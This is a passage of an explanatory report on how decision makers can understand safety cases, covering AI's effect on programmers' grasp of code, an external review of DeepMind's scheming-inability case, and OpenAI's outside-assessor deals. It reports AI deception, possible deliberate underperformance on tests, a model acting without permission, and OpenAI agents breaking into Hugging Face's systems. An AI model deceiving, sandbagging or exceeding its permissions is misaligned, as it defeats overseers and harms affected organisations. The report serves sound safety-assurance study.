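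The experimenter then switched off the AI, put a fault into each person's program and gave them 30 minutes to fix it. The fault made the program appear to save a course when it had not. The repair needed no new technique, because both AI groups had working versions of that code earlier.

| Group | Average score for the application | Average time to build it | Repaired the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
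| No AI | 65% | 88 minutes | 18 of 26 |
| Free use of AI | 92% | 48 minutes | 6 of 26 |
| AI with required explanations | 89% | 65 minutes | 16 of 26 |

People with free use of AI built the best applications in the least time, but most of them could not repair what they had built. Requiring explanations added about 16 minutes and restored most of the ability to repair. Repair rates in the two AI groups differed by 38 percentage points. Because the groups were small, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 to 63 points, so its direction is much more certain than its size.

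Sankaranarayanan also calculates the debt by subtracting each group's repair rate from its average score, which gives 69 points for free use of AI, 28 with explanations and −4 without AI. These figures mix a score for programs with a proportion of people, so the repair rates are easier to interpret. The group without AI is also not fully comparable with the others, because its participants had met only 42 per cent of the requirements when time ran out and so probably had less code to search for the fault. The people who had to explain the code spent longer working with it, and Sankaranarayanan accepts that the delay itself may have helped.

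These findings may apply less to an expert assessor. The participants were about 22 years old and had never used the programming framework professionally, whereas an assessor with 20 years' experience of pumps can fit an AI's draft into what they already know. But parts of a new system are unfamiliar even to an expert, and Sankaranarayanan cites two studies of people closer to an assessor's position. When professional developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, those with AI help did 17 per cent worse on tests of understanding and were not significantly faster. In an experiment with 758 management consultants, AI improved work on tasks that suited it, but on a task beyond its ability, the consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. The consultants had no good way to tell in advance which kind of task they had.

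The closest parallel to the novices is the author of the case, since assessors have always had to read other people's work. If the pump's engineer lets a model write the case, the engineer never works out why the limiter needs the concentration. Asking the author is also one of the best ways for an assessor to test a doubtful claim, and this engineer could only reread the draft to answer.

None of the experiments described here gave assessors an AI tool and then measured how well they understood the system. Graydon and Lehman called for such experiments in 2025. For now, the argument that AI weakens an assessor's understanding rests on evidence from related kinds of work. That evidence justifies caution, but it doesn't show how large the loss would be.

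### Licensing documents

Fingleton's taskforce wants more AI in nuclear licensing, while the AI Now Institute wants a ban. The evidence can't yet settle this dispute, because none of the studies above compares the errors that people and models make on a real licence application.

A ban on using AI to write assurance cases would be hard to enforce. Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, note that cases written by people can be difficult to tell from cases written by language models. An applicant could edit a model's first draft and submit it without disclosing that a model was used.

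A more practical test is ONR's expectation that owners understand their safety cases, including other people's work on them. ONR wrote this with contractors in mind, but an inspector could apply it unchanged to AI-written work by picking a page of the application and asking the owner to explain it. The result would rightly depend on whether the owner understood the work, not on whether AI or a consultant had produced it.

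### Letting the machine ask the questions

The experiment that shows the danger also provides the best evidence for using AI well. The six people who had free use of AI and still repaired their programs had asked the model for explanations an average of 4.2 times each, compared with 0.4 times for those who failed. Sankaranarayanan compares those who succeeded to people with a consultant and those who failed to people with a contractor. The six may already have been more curious or more able, so their habits may not explain their success. But people were assigned at random to the group that had to explain its code, and that group did much better with the same model.

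In that group a machine was asking the questions. Something similar would be easy to arrange for the hospital director. Before the director reads the assessor's report, a model could ask what information the limiter needs to calculate a dose, and keep asking until the director mentions the concentration of the bag. A director who would be embarrassed to admit ignorance to the head of pharmacy might admit it to a computer. The model could also explain the same point more times than most engineers would have the patience for.

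The model's explanations carry more risk than its questions, because the director may believe a fluent but mistaken explanation for years, whereas a bad question wastes a minute. Bloomfield lists persuasiveness among the dangers of these systems for this reason. It would be sensible to have the model quote the page of the case that supports each explanation, and to check the important explanations with a person.

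An AI examiner may also be too lenient. In the wildfire study, the product's manager and a language model both scored the reasons a weak AI system gave for its judgements. The manager's average score was about 2 out of 5, and the language model's was about 3.2. If the director's examiner is equally lenient, a vague answer about "checking the bags" might pass. In the programming experiment, most of the rejected explanations merely repeated the prompt or the names in the code, so a strict examiner would have many answers to reject.

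Any trial should include a cheaper alternative. Graydon and Lehman suggest that if models have absorbed common patterns of doubt, people could use the same patterns as a printed checklist. A card with the question "What does the software assume about the drug?" costs almost nothing and carries no risk of fabricated output. A model's advantage is that it can generate follow-up questions based on the answer. If the director says that every bag holds 1 milligram per millilitre, the model can generate questions about how they know and when somebody last looked. It cannot find out whether the pharmacy changed supplier last week, so the director will still have to read a label.

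## Safety cases for frontier AI models

Assessing a language model is harder than checking a hazard analysis it drafted for the infusion pump, because an engineer can compare the draft with the pump. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and several developers now write safety cases for them or plan to. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), an influential early paper, presents safety cases as one way for developers to explain their decisions about these models.

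Engineers can explain why the pump's limiter refuses a command because they wrote it. Developers train a frontier model on vast amounts of data and cannot fully explain its behaviour, so their evidence comes largely from testing it. They also replace models quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing the previous version, GPT-6 Astra. The newsletter thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, called this release cycle too fast.

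The developer also holds most of the evidence. An ONR inspector can walk round a nuclear plant to see whether the safety case describes it accurately, but an outside reviewer usually sees a model's training records only if the developer agrees.

### The model and the limits on its use

A developer that cannot explain its model may still be able to explain the limits on the model's use. The pump's limiter, for example, blocks excessive doses no matter which program sets the rate. A decision maker may not know why a model wrote a line of code, but can understand that a named engineer has to approve it and know who can switch the model off.

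*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* lists 11 components of this larger system, of which the trained model is only one. Others include the people who set its tasks and approve its work, its memory, its access permissions, the software through which it uses tools, and the monitors and logs. People designed those parts and can explain them. Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory that produced the safety case, tested only the trained model.

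Some of these components also extend what the model can do. A model with memory and web access can learn things about its situation that it did not know during a test. A decision maker therefore has to know what the surrounding software makes possible, as well as what it blocks, to understand the limits on a model.

### DeepMind's argument

DeepMind published its case in May 2025. It concerns scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm in this way, from two premises:

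- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

The conclusion follows, and DeepMind never has to prove that the model's aims are good, which would be much harder. But a great deal depends on the first premise. Suppose, with invented figures, that tests make DeepMind 95 per cent sure that the model lacks stealth and 95 per cent sure that it lacks awareness. If the two doubts are independent, the chance that it has both abilities is

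0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025,

or a quarter of 1 per cent. If DeepMind is only 80 per cent sure that severe harm requires both abilities, however, the argument supports its conclusion with confidence of about

0.8 × 0.9975 ≈ 0.80.

More tests of the model could hardly raise this figure, because the remaining doubt concerns the theory that makes the tests relevant.

### How the reviewers worked

Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months. Each read it alone and wrote down their doubts before the group discussed it. They then worked out what system the case covered, made their own list of ways it could cause harm, and searched every step for defeaters. Two of them each took one branch of the argument, then criticised each other's work. The team also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify deployment. This followed Nancy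 Leveson's advice to try to show that a system is unsafe.

The reviewers' combined first impressions already included many of the later findings, and the reviewers with more experience of AI and safety assurance noticed more. A decision maker with little time could therefore learn a lot by asking several experienced people to read a case separately. The reviewers also found that they had never followed up some of their early doubts, such as whether a model might have part of an ability rather than all or none of it.

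### A claim wider than its argument

The top claim in DeepMind's diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The text is mostly about harm through scheming, and in the abstract DeepMind claims only that the model is "almost certainly incapable" of causing such harm. Someone who read only the diagram might think DeepMind had also ruled out harm from criminals misusing the model or from the model's unintended errors.

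Before starting their review, the reviewers asked DeepMind about the top claim and understood its broad wording to be deliberate. DeepMind assumed that human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. It reasoned that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. DeepMind labelled the support for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees.

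They gave two counterexamples, both accidents that required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

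CrowdStrike is the stronger example because Knight Capital lost less than half of the reviewers' threshold for severe financial harm, which was $1 billion from a single incident. The reviewers chose that threshold themselves because DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the case. Both incidents were accidents, so they are stronger evidence against the wide claim in the diagram than against the narrower one about scheming, which is covert by definition. But even the narrower claim needs a reason why only the stealthiest model could succeed, and DeepMind's comparison with employees does not provide one.

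### What the tests supported

The reviewers asked whether DeepMind's tests measured the right abilities, whether the model clearly did badly on them, and whether the results would carry over to real use. They used the reasoning behind confirmation measures but gave their verdicts in words, because any numbers would have been highly subjective.

For both stealth and situational awareness, they found moderate support for the claim that the model did not reliably show the ability in DeepMind's tests. They found only weak support for the claim the safety case depends on, that the model lacked the ability in real use. They also objected that DeepMind had not proved that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming. It isn't clear that any developer can meet this high standard yet.

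### What the reviewers could not see

DeepMind explained the top claim to the reviewers and had a chance to comment on a draft, but had no other contact with them. The reviewers had no description of the full system, no hazard analysis beyond the published paper, and no details of the oversight that the wide claim depended on. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They spent part of their four person-months reconstructing this information.

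The reviewers could not establish whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide anything. The document that accompanies Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but in its later safety framework DeepMind calls its approach to this risk exploratory. The reviewers judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision. If DeepMind meant it as research, it did not try to provide some of what they found missing. They praised the case as unusually explicit and said that its gaps, which they could examine only because DeepMind had published it, reflect the state of the field.

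DeepMind expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months. A single round of review took three months, and the results appeared in April 2026, eleven months after the case. Meanwhile, DeepMind was probably adding the abilities whose absence the case relied on, because models are more useful when they plan better and know more about their circumstances. The reviewers wanted such a case to state which observations would make it invalid.

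### What a customer would need

If the pump's manufacturer wanted to use a frontier model to write the limiter's code, even a perfect version of DeepMind's case would be little help. The case concerns use inside the developer's own organisation, where different people check the model's work and the model has different permissions. It also covers only severe harm. The manufacturer has to prevent an overdose in a single patient, which is far below a threshold of $1 billion or 100 deaths.

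Barrett and colleagues studied a similar decision at RobotCorp, an invented robotics company. They concluded that customers would benefit from component safety cases, which would cover the general-purpose model as one part of a larger system, but that frontier developers do not currently provide them. For the pump, a component case might contain the following (the examples are invented):

| Part of the component case | What the developer might state | What the manufacturer would have to do |
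|---|---|---|
| Conditions of use | Tests covered code that an engineer read line by line before use | Make sure that its own engineers read every line |
| Known failure modes | The model sometimes confuses milligrams with micrograms | Have someone check the units without using the model |
| Limits of validity | The case covers one version, without web access, until a stated date | Reassess the model before using another version or connecting it to the web |

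DeepMind's reviewers also recommend naming the events that should trigger a reassessment, such as a model update, a jump in ability or a change in use. If a developer updates its model without notice, the manufacturer is in the same position as a pharmacy whose supplier changes the strength of the bags without telling it.

A developer cannot foresee everything customers will do with a general-purpose model, and may not want to publish the model's weaknesses. It could still write a safety case for one common use, such as coding under human review, and show confidential evidence to reviewers whom both it and its customers trust. A manufacturer that used the model in a hospital infusion pump would then need its own safety case for the pump, because the model's developer knows nothing about the hospital's infusion bags.

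### The criticism that developers borrowed only the name

Some safety engineers doubt that safety cases for frontier AI models deserve the name. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a paper for the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, argues that AI researchers borrowed the term but left out much of the practice. People recommend safety cases for AI because nuclear power and aviation have used them successfully, but that record is a good reason only if AI developers also adopt the methods that produced it.

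Feakins and colleagues think the biggest omission from safety cases for frontier AI is safety work throughout a system's life. Safety engineers begin by defining the system and its hazards. They remove the hazards they can, reduce the risk from the others, record what remains, and keep doing this until the system is taken out of use. Cases for AI mostly rely on tests of a finished model. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aerospace system is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and not just because test aircraft did not crash. For an AI model, those decisions might include which dangerous material to leave out of the training data, or whether to adopt a design whose reasoning is harder to follow.

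They also object to the idea that a developer's culture matters only in the safety case for a weak model. They think the organisation around a model matters more when the model is more capable and opaque. One of their smaller complaints is that an influential paper recommends reviewing "risk cases" alongside safety cases, although Haddon-Cave meant his Risk Case to replace the safety case and the Ministry of Defence rejected his proposal.

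The papers that Feakins and colleagues criticise have a partial defence. Some discuss risk assessment and work before release, and one says that developers could adapt its framework to decisions about training. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this but find the treatment too brief. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, goes further and argues that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risk throughout development. But the Nimrod team could draw on traditional safety engineering and still produced paperwork, so Greenblatt's worry applies to traditional safety cases too.

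The main criticism seems right about DeepMind's case. The case's reviewers also concluded that product tests are not enough without evidence about the organisation and process behind the product, though they come from the same tradition as the critics and might be expected to agree. It is less clear that the traditional methods will work for AI. Feakins and colleagues give an example argument about a frontier model, but it has "X%" in place of many of the test results. They also accept that many of their field's numerical methods may not work well for such unpredictable systems.

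### What developers have promised

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two months later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" because it doubted that anyone could yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation.

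This partly meets the demand for work during development, but the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and not the use of the finished model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. thezvi thought OpenAI would be "miles ahead" of current practice if it carried out the guidelines in full, but was not sure that would be enough.

By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass one safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and another before public release. An internal advisory group "may" review the company's decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This wording does not commit either body to understanding a safety case before the model moves to the next stage.

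Internal tests can change OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. It could make this decision without knowing why the model deceived people. Explaining the deception would matter more if OpenAI wanted to claim that it had fixed the problem.

### Letting outsiders check

In October 2025 and March 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published reviews of Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's own models. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, with "employee-like access". That month, OpenAI's head of alignment research said that decisions about AI need "evidence that people outside the companies building frontier models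 can examine", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The terms below come from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and from *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

| Assessor | What it has to understand | A limit on its work |
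|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | OpenAI selects the employees it can interview |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of alignment | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
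| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's task is the closest to reviewing a safety case. A team of six will spend four months testing four claims, including that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any subversion. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, so that readers at least know something is missing.

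Critics say this is much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. She says employees "help you find your blind spots". If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Boeing's engineers faced a similar obstacle when they wanted to raise a concern with the FAA. thezvi adds that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

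Besides access to records, assessors need enough time and people to read them. After the Hugging Face incident, Greenblatt and two METR employees spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated a lot of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

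### What the law can require

Some of these checks are no longer entirely voluntary. According to CIO Dive, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers to disclose how they manage risk, and the EU's code of practice calls for technical documentation that EU officials can review. Californians can compare a company's conduct with its stated procedures, while EU officials have to understand documents that the developer wrote. A company could meet either requirement even if the person who approves its models could not explain the documents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has also agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

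Audit laws, such as Illinois's SB 315, bring in an outside auditor. How much an audit achieves depends on what the auditor has to check. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its procedures has to understand those procedures, and could pass a company that carefully followed a bad argument. To judge whether the argument is sound, the auditor would have to do what DeepMind's reviewers did, and would need the information those reviewers lacked.

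### When nobody can explain the model

Barrett and colleagues observe that it may be useful to know that one cannot understand a highly advanced AI. Should a decision maker who knows this count it against deployment?

How well assessors understand a model should count if the safety argument depends on how the model works. For example, engineers testing a pump's limiter can list the ways it could fail and use that list to judge how strong the evidence from a passed test is. For a model that nobody can explain, making such a list involves far more guesswork, so a passed test is weaker evidence of safety.

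However, a rule against deploying any system that people cannot fully explain would go too far, because it would forbid every frontier model, even one that only drafts letters for a person to read and send. Refusing a useful system can also cause harm, as the grounded Chinooks showed. If well-understood limits would prevent a model from causing harm whatever it did, the decision maker can leave the task of understanding its inner workings to researchers.

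The hard cases are those where the limits depend on people keeping up with the model. DeepMind's reviewers warn that AI systems may produce more work than people can realistically review. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI similarly warns that, without sufficient safeguards, self-improving AI could advance faster than humans can understand or supervise.

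The pump's manufacturer might reasonably let a model write 100 lines of code for the limiter, because an engineer can understand those lines without understanding the model. If the model rewrote all the pump's software every night, the engineer could not read the code in time. The manufacturer would then be relying on a model that nobody could explain, which would be a strong reason not to allow the rewrites.

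## Documents and tests that make understanding visible

An engineer's signature approving 100 lines of a model's code for the pump's limiter doesn't show whether the engineer worked through every line or only glanced at them. Regulators already want people to understand what they sign. In *Assessment of Change Safety Cases*, guidance from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, the assessor begins by understanding a change and how its safety case is organised. But an assessor can sincerely believe they have done this and be wrong, like the people who thought they could explain a zip.

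In April 2026, Bloomfield proposed two documents to make understanding visible. An Understanding Basis justifies why the available understanding is enough for a particular decision. In a Personal Understanding Statement, a decision maker states, with evidence, what they understand, what they do not, and whether the gap matters. Barrett and colleagues, including Bloomfield, worked out the details and tried both documents on a fictional company. In their version, someone who knows the system well writes the Basis, and the decision maker writes the Statement.

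### The Understanding Basis

The Understanding Basis starts with a safety case in the Assurance 2.0 style and a description of the system and its surroundings. Its author then adds five kinds of analysis. (The pump examples are invented.)

| Part of the Basis | What the author has to show or look for | A problem it might reveal in the pump's case |
|---|---|---|
| Internal coherence | The parts of the case agree, and the conclusion survives the doubts against it | One page relies on nurses responding to alarms, and another says that they silence most of them |
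| Tethering | The evidence is trustworthy and bears on the claim | The engineers ran the 5,000 test commands on an older version of the limiter |
| True-enough simplifications | Each simplification helps people understand, and its error doesn't matter for this decision | The case treats the flow as steady, even for drugs that wear off in a minute |
| External coherence | The case agrees with outside knowledge, or the author can explain why it differs | Other hospitals scan the label on every bag, and this one does not |
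| Pathological coherence | The case doesn't hang together only because somebody left things out | A technician reported a pump that ran fast, and nobody mentioned it in the case |

Internal coherence adds the least, because Assurance 2.0 already includes most of the work. Barrett and colleagues add some prompts for finding contradictions between parts of a case that look fine separately. One is to check whether specialists use the same word differently. If "dose" means milligrams per hour to the engineer and the contents of a whole bag to the pharmacist, they could both accept the same sentence while believing different things about the pump.

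Tethering also builds on the existing practice of citing test records in a case. The Basis adds explicit claims about where a record came from and why people should trust it. The author can then use confirmation measures to judge how strongly the record supports the argument.

How directly evidence can support a claim about a system depends on whether the system exists and can be tested. Engineers can measure a simple pump. They can only partly test a pump that runs a learned program, so they have to extrapolate. For a pump that exists only as a design, they rely on earlier models, component tests and established theory. For a system unlike anything before it, they rely on analogies and disputed theories, so a reviewer can assess their reasoning without being able to check the conclusion.

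Barrett and colleagues faced this last situation when they sketched a Basis for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that superintelligent AI built with current techniques would cause human extinction. No superintelligence exists to test, so the evidence supports the conclusion only indirectly, through the argument's theories and simplifications. Those simplifications therefore need closer examination than the ones in a case for a pump.

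Every safety case contains simplifications, but authors rarely list them. For the Basis, the author identifies each possible simplification and decides whether it is a felicitous falsehood, a useful assumption or a reason for doubt. For the pump, the author would have to distinguish the steady flow from the assumption about the bags. Doing so could draw attention to the bags even if the author was first looking for something else.

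In the trial, the team examined four candidate felicitous falsehoods from DeepMind's safety case, including the idea that an AI's stealth is equivalent to a human's. None of them qualified. Three had too little evidence, and the team recorded them as defeaters. The fourth no longer mattered because the team had replaced that part of the argument.

The author checks external coherence by looking for agreement with other sources and for surprises. The team compared its case with guidance on insider risk from the UK's National Protective Security Authority, since an AI that works covertly against a company resembles a disloyal employee. The team found that its case did not cover the possibility that the AI might influence staff, improve a malicious employee's skills, or help an outsider get into the company's systems.

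External coherence seems the most valuable addition, because authors who reread their own case have only their own ideas to draw on. Someone who compares the pump's case with reports of drug errors at other hospitals might find several about bags of the wrong strength. The result still depends on which sources the author chooses, since reports about faulty motors would not mention bags.

Pathological coherence is the hardest problem to find. Barrett and colleagues suggest asking whether the author has admitted a doubt in one place and neutralised it in another, smoothed away an expert's dissent, or explained every anomaly too easily. In the trial, the team recorded "None identified", but the member who studied the safety justification was uneasy because the oversight argument seemed so complete. Under the team's own rules, such unease should trigger a search for pathological coherence, so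 "None identified" is weak evidence that there was none. People who have left something out of a case will find it hard to notice its absence, so an outsider should probably do this check.

### The Personal Understanding Statement

A director could have an excellent Understanding Basis (UB) and never read it. The Personal Understanding Statement is the director's own small assurance case about what they understand. Its top claim is "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D, on the basis of UB". It extends the sentencing statement, an existing part of Assurance 2.0 in which a decision maker explains their judgement on a case.

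The claim covers four objects of understanding:

| Object | What the director has to grasp about the pump |
|---|---|
| Safety justification | Why the three sub-claims and the assumption about the bags support the top claim |
| System in context | How the pump, bags, nurses and wards affect one another, and what the case excludes |
| Decision | What approval would allow, who could suffer if it is wrong, and how to reverse it |
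| Choice of decision frame | Why the hospital is considering this pump and not, for example, label scanners for its old pumps |

Barrett and colleagues treat the choice of frame as a pass-or-fail requirement, because a director who understands everything else may still have answered the wrong question.

For each of the four objects, the director gives evidence that they can reason from the case's evidence to its claim, explain the argument in their own words, predict what a change would do, challenge the case with new doubts, and revise it when something turns out to be false. The director also marks each piece of evidence as direct grasp or warranted deference.

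The director has to have these abilities personally. A case may contain a calculation of how the dose changes with the concentration, but this only shows that the person who did the calculation could predict the change. The director shows the same ability by saying how double-strength bags would affect the dose before looking it up.

The most useful part of the Statement may be its register of things the director does not fully understand. The director fills it in by answering "Do I grasp this?" and "Does my decision depend on grasping it?" for each item, as in these two rows about the pump:

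| Item | Do I grasp this? | Does my decision depend on grasping it? | What I will do |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the limiter's software stores each limit | Its role only | No. I need to know only that it uses the right limit, and the pharmacist and engineers have checked that | Record the gap and take no action |
| How news of a stronger bag reaches the technician who programs the pumps | Partially | Yes. If the news does not arrive, a patient could get twice the intended dose | Ask the pharmacist and technician to show me what happened last time. Until then, approve only drugs stocked in one strength |

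Barrett and colleagues call a gap like the one about the software "felicitous ignorance". The gap about the stronger bags is a defeater of the director's own claim to understand enough. The restriction to drugs in one strength changes the decision, which makes this second gap smaller.

A director can list only the gaps they know about. Barrett and colleagues therefore borrow a method from HAZOP (hazard and operability study), in which engineers apply a fixed set of words to each part of a system to prompt ideas about what could go wrong. Their words include "partial", "deferred" and "assumed". A director who applied "assumed" to the dose calculation would ask what the software assumes about the drug. The director also writes down any lingering unease, which becomes a defeater if investigation does not remove it.

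At the end, the director can judge their understanding sufficient, sufficient with reservations, or insufficient. If it is insufficient, the author may have to revise the Basis, because a badly written page or a gap in the argument may have caused the director's confusion.

### Tests that a director could fail

A Statement needs good evidence, because a director can write "I understand the bags" without understanding them. Bloomfield uses the term "designed friction" for deliberate pauses, prompts and demands for explanation that expose shallow understanding. Barrett and colleagues turned this idea into tests. They listed 34 for RobotCorp, the fictional company in their trial, and developed 33 of them.

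| Test | How the decision maker passes | A version for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided explanation | After 15 minutes of questions, the listener can restate the hazards and controls correctly. The decision maker never falls back on "The case says so" | The director explains the limiter to a nurse who has never used the pump |
| Prediction before the answer | At least five of six predictions about hidden changes are correct or well reasoned. Any confident mistake goes into the register | The examiner says that the pharmacy has bought stronger bags, and the director writes down what will happen |
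| Planted errors | The decision maker finds and explains every error, without knowing how many there are | In a copy of the case, the examiner changes "adult wards" to "all wards" in one place |
| New doubts without AI help | In 90 minutes, the decision maker finds at least two doubts that an expert judges new and credible | The director works through the pump's claims with the HAZOP words and a pencil |

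In the explanation test, the listener judges whether the speaker understands, which is sensible because the speaker's own feeling of understanding is unreliable. The listener should not already know the case, since someone who does will fill in missing steps without noticing. But a listener can also perfectly restate an explanation that is clear but wrong, so the pump's explanation test also needs an expert to check the explanation. In another test, the decision maker writes one page for a worker on RobotCorp's production line, and an expert checks whether the page contains misleading simplifications and whether the reader can answer basic questions.

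A written prediction prevents the director from saying afterwards that they had expected the result. It is also fairly resistant to guessing. If the director only had to say whether each of six changes would make an overdose more likely, someone who guessed would get at least five right with a probability of

(6 + 1) ÷ 2⁶ ≈ 0.11,

or about 11 per cent. A director who predicts each change correctly 90 per cent of the time would pass about 89 per cent of the time. The gap will be narrower if the examiner is generous about what counts as "well reasoned".

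One of the pass marks in the appendix is much too easy. In a prediction test on the safety justification, the decision maker passes if the prediction and the outcome are both recorded before anyone compares them. A director could wrongly predict that stronger bags make no difference and still pass. It would be better to require five out of six here as well.

Planting several errors distinguishes careful readers from careless ones much better than planting one. Suppose a careful director finds each error with a probability of 0.9 and a careless one with a probability of 0.3, independently of the others:

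| Number of errors | Careful director finds them all | Careless director finds them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% |
| 3 | 73% | 3% |

With three errors, the careful director is 27 times as likely to pass as the careless one, compared with three times as likely with one error. But a careful director will fail more than a quarter of the time, so the hospital should treat a failure as a reason to discuss the missed error and try again, not as proof of incompetence. It should plant errors only in a marked copy, in case somebody forgets to remove them.

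Examiners can plant only the kinds of error they can imagine, so they won't plant one about the bags if the bags haven't occurred to anyone. The search for new doubts partly makes up for this. Working without AI shows whether the director can question the case or has been relying on a model to do it. Bloomfield also suggests giving reviewers a plausible but flawed AI-generated output to see whether they challenge it.

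A test that decision makers mark themselves gives other people little more evidence than the decision makers' own assurance that they understand. Decision makers mark five of the 16 tests on RobotCorp's decision and choice of frame. In another, they estimate the cost of refusing or delaying the project, and Barrett and colleagues admit that nobody in the project group can check that estimate accurately. Such exercises can still be useful. For example, a director who imagines that the decision has proved unsafe six months later, and traces the mistake back, may have a doubt they would not otherwise have had.

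### The RobotCorp trial

RobotCorp, the company in the story, makes robots that work alongside people in places such as car factories and laboratories. Its chief executive wants to speed up programming with an AI coding agent based on Gemini 2.5, the model in DeepMind's safety case. The company already has a safety case for code written by people, so the question is what new dangers the agent brings.

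A team of four worked on this for 12 weeks, playing the parts of domain expert and decision maker. Their backgrounds included safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy. A research leader and Bloomfield, who developed the method, supported them.

The team first tried to use DeepMind's case as a component of RobotCorp's, and found doubts that it could not answer. It then narrowed the proposed use, mapped the ways in which the agent could cause harm, and added safeguards. After collecting defeaters, it looked for simplifications, contradictions and disagreements with outside sources. Finally, it designed the tests of understanding and revised the case. The project changed a great deal along the way:

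| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to deploy Gemini 2.5 for general use in the company | Whether to pay for more work on safeguards and evidence for a coding agent |
| System | The AI model | The model, its permissions, the checks on its code and the physical limits on the robots |
| Main argument | The model is unable to scheme | Checks catch harmful code, and the robots' physical limits prevent harm from code that gets through |
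| Evidence | DeepMind's tests of the model | Mostly still to be gathered |

The team was right to change the decision. It could not justify letting the agent write code for robots that work beside people, but a decision to fund more safety work is easy to reverse and needs less understanding. For example, one member did not know whether a recall of robots with faulty code would work on a large scale, which matters for deployment but not for funding. A manager who has already spent a lot on safeguards may want to deploy regardless of the test results, so the company should keep this gap in understanding open in the register when it approves the money.

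The team also withdrew DeepMind's comparison between overseeing employees and overseeing an AI, because it could find no measurement that would support or undermine the comparison. In the new argument, engineers would put harmful changes into the code and measure how many the checks caught, while keeping false alarms at a rate programmers could tolerate. Because the checks could fail this test, a good result would be evidence that they work.

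Barrett and colleagues conclude that analysing understanding "drove the engineering". The trial only partly supports this. The first narrowing of the decision followed a review of DeepMind's case, and the team could also draw on an earlier external review, so an ordinary safety review might have led to the same change. Most of the analyses new to the Understanding Basis came later, and the team had no time to follow up the surprises from the guidance on insider risk.

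There is better evidence for the Personal Understanding Statement. Writing it made team members admit that they still did not understand parts of a case they had helped to build. One member had to base a decision on the claim that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months was below 1 in 10,000. When asked how well they understood where that number came from, they answered "Not at all". The team noted elsewhere that nobody had derived the number, so the answer had revealed a gap in the case as well as in that member's understanding.

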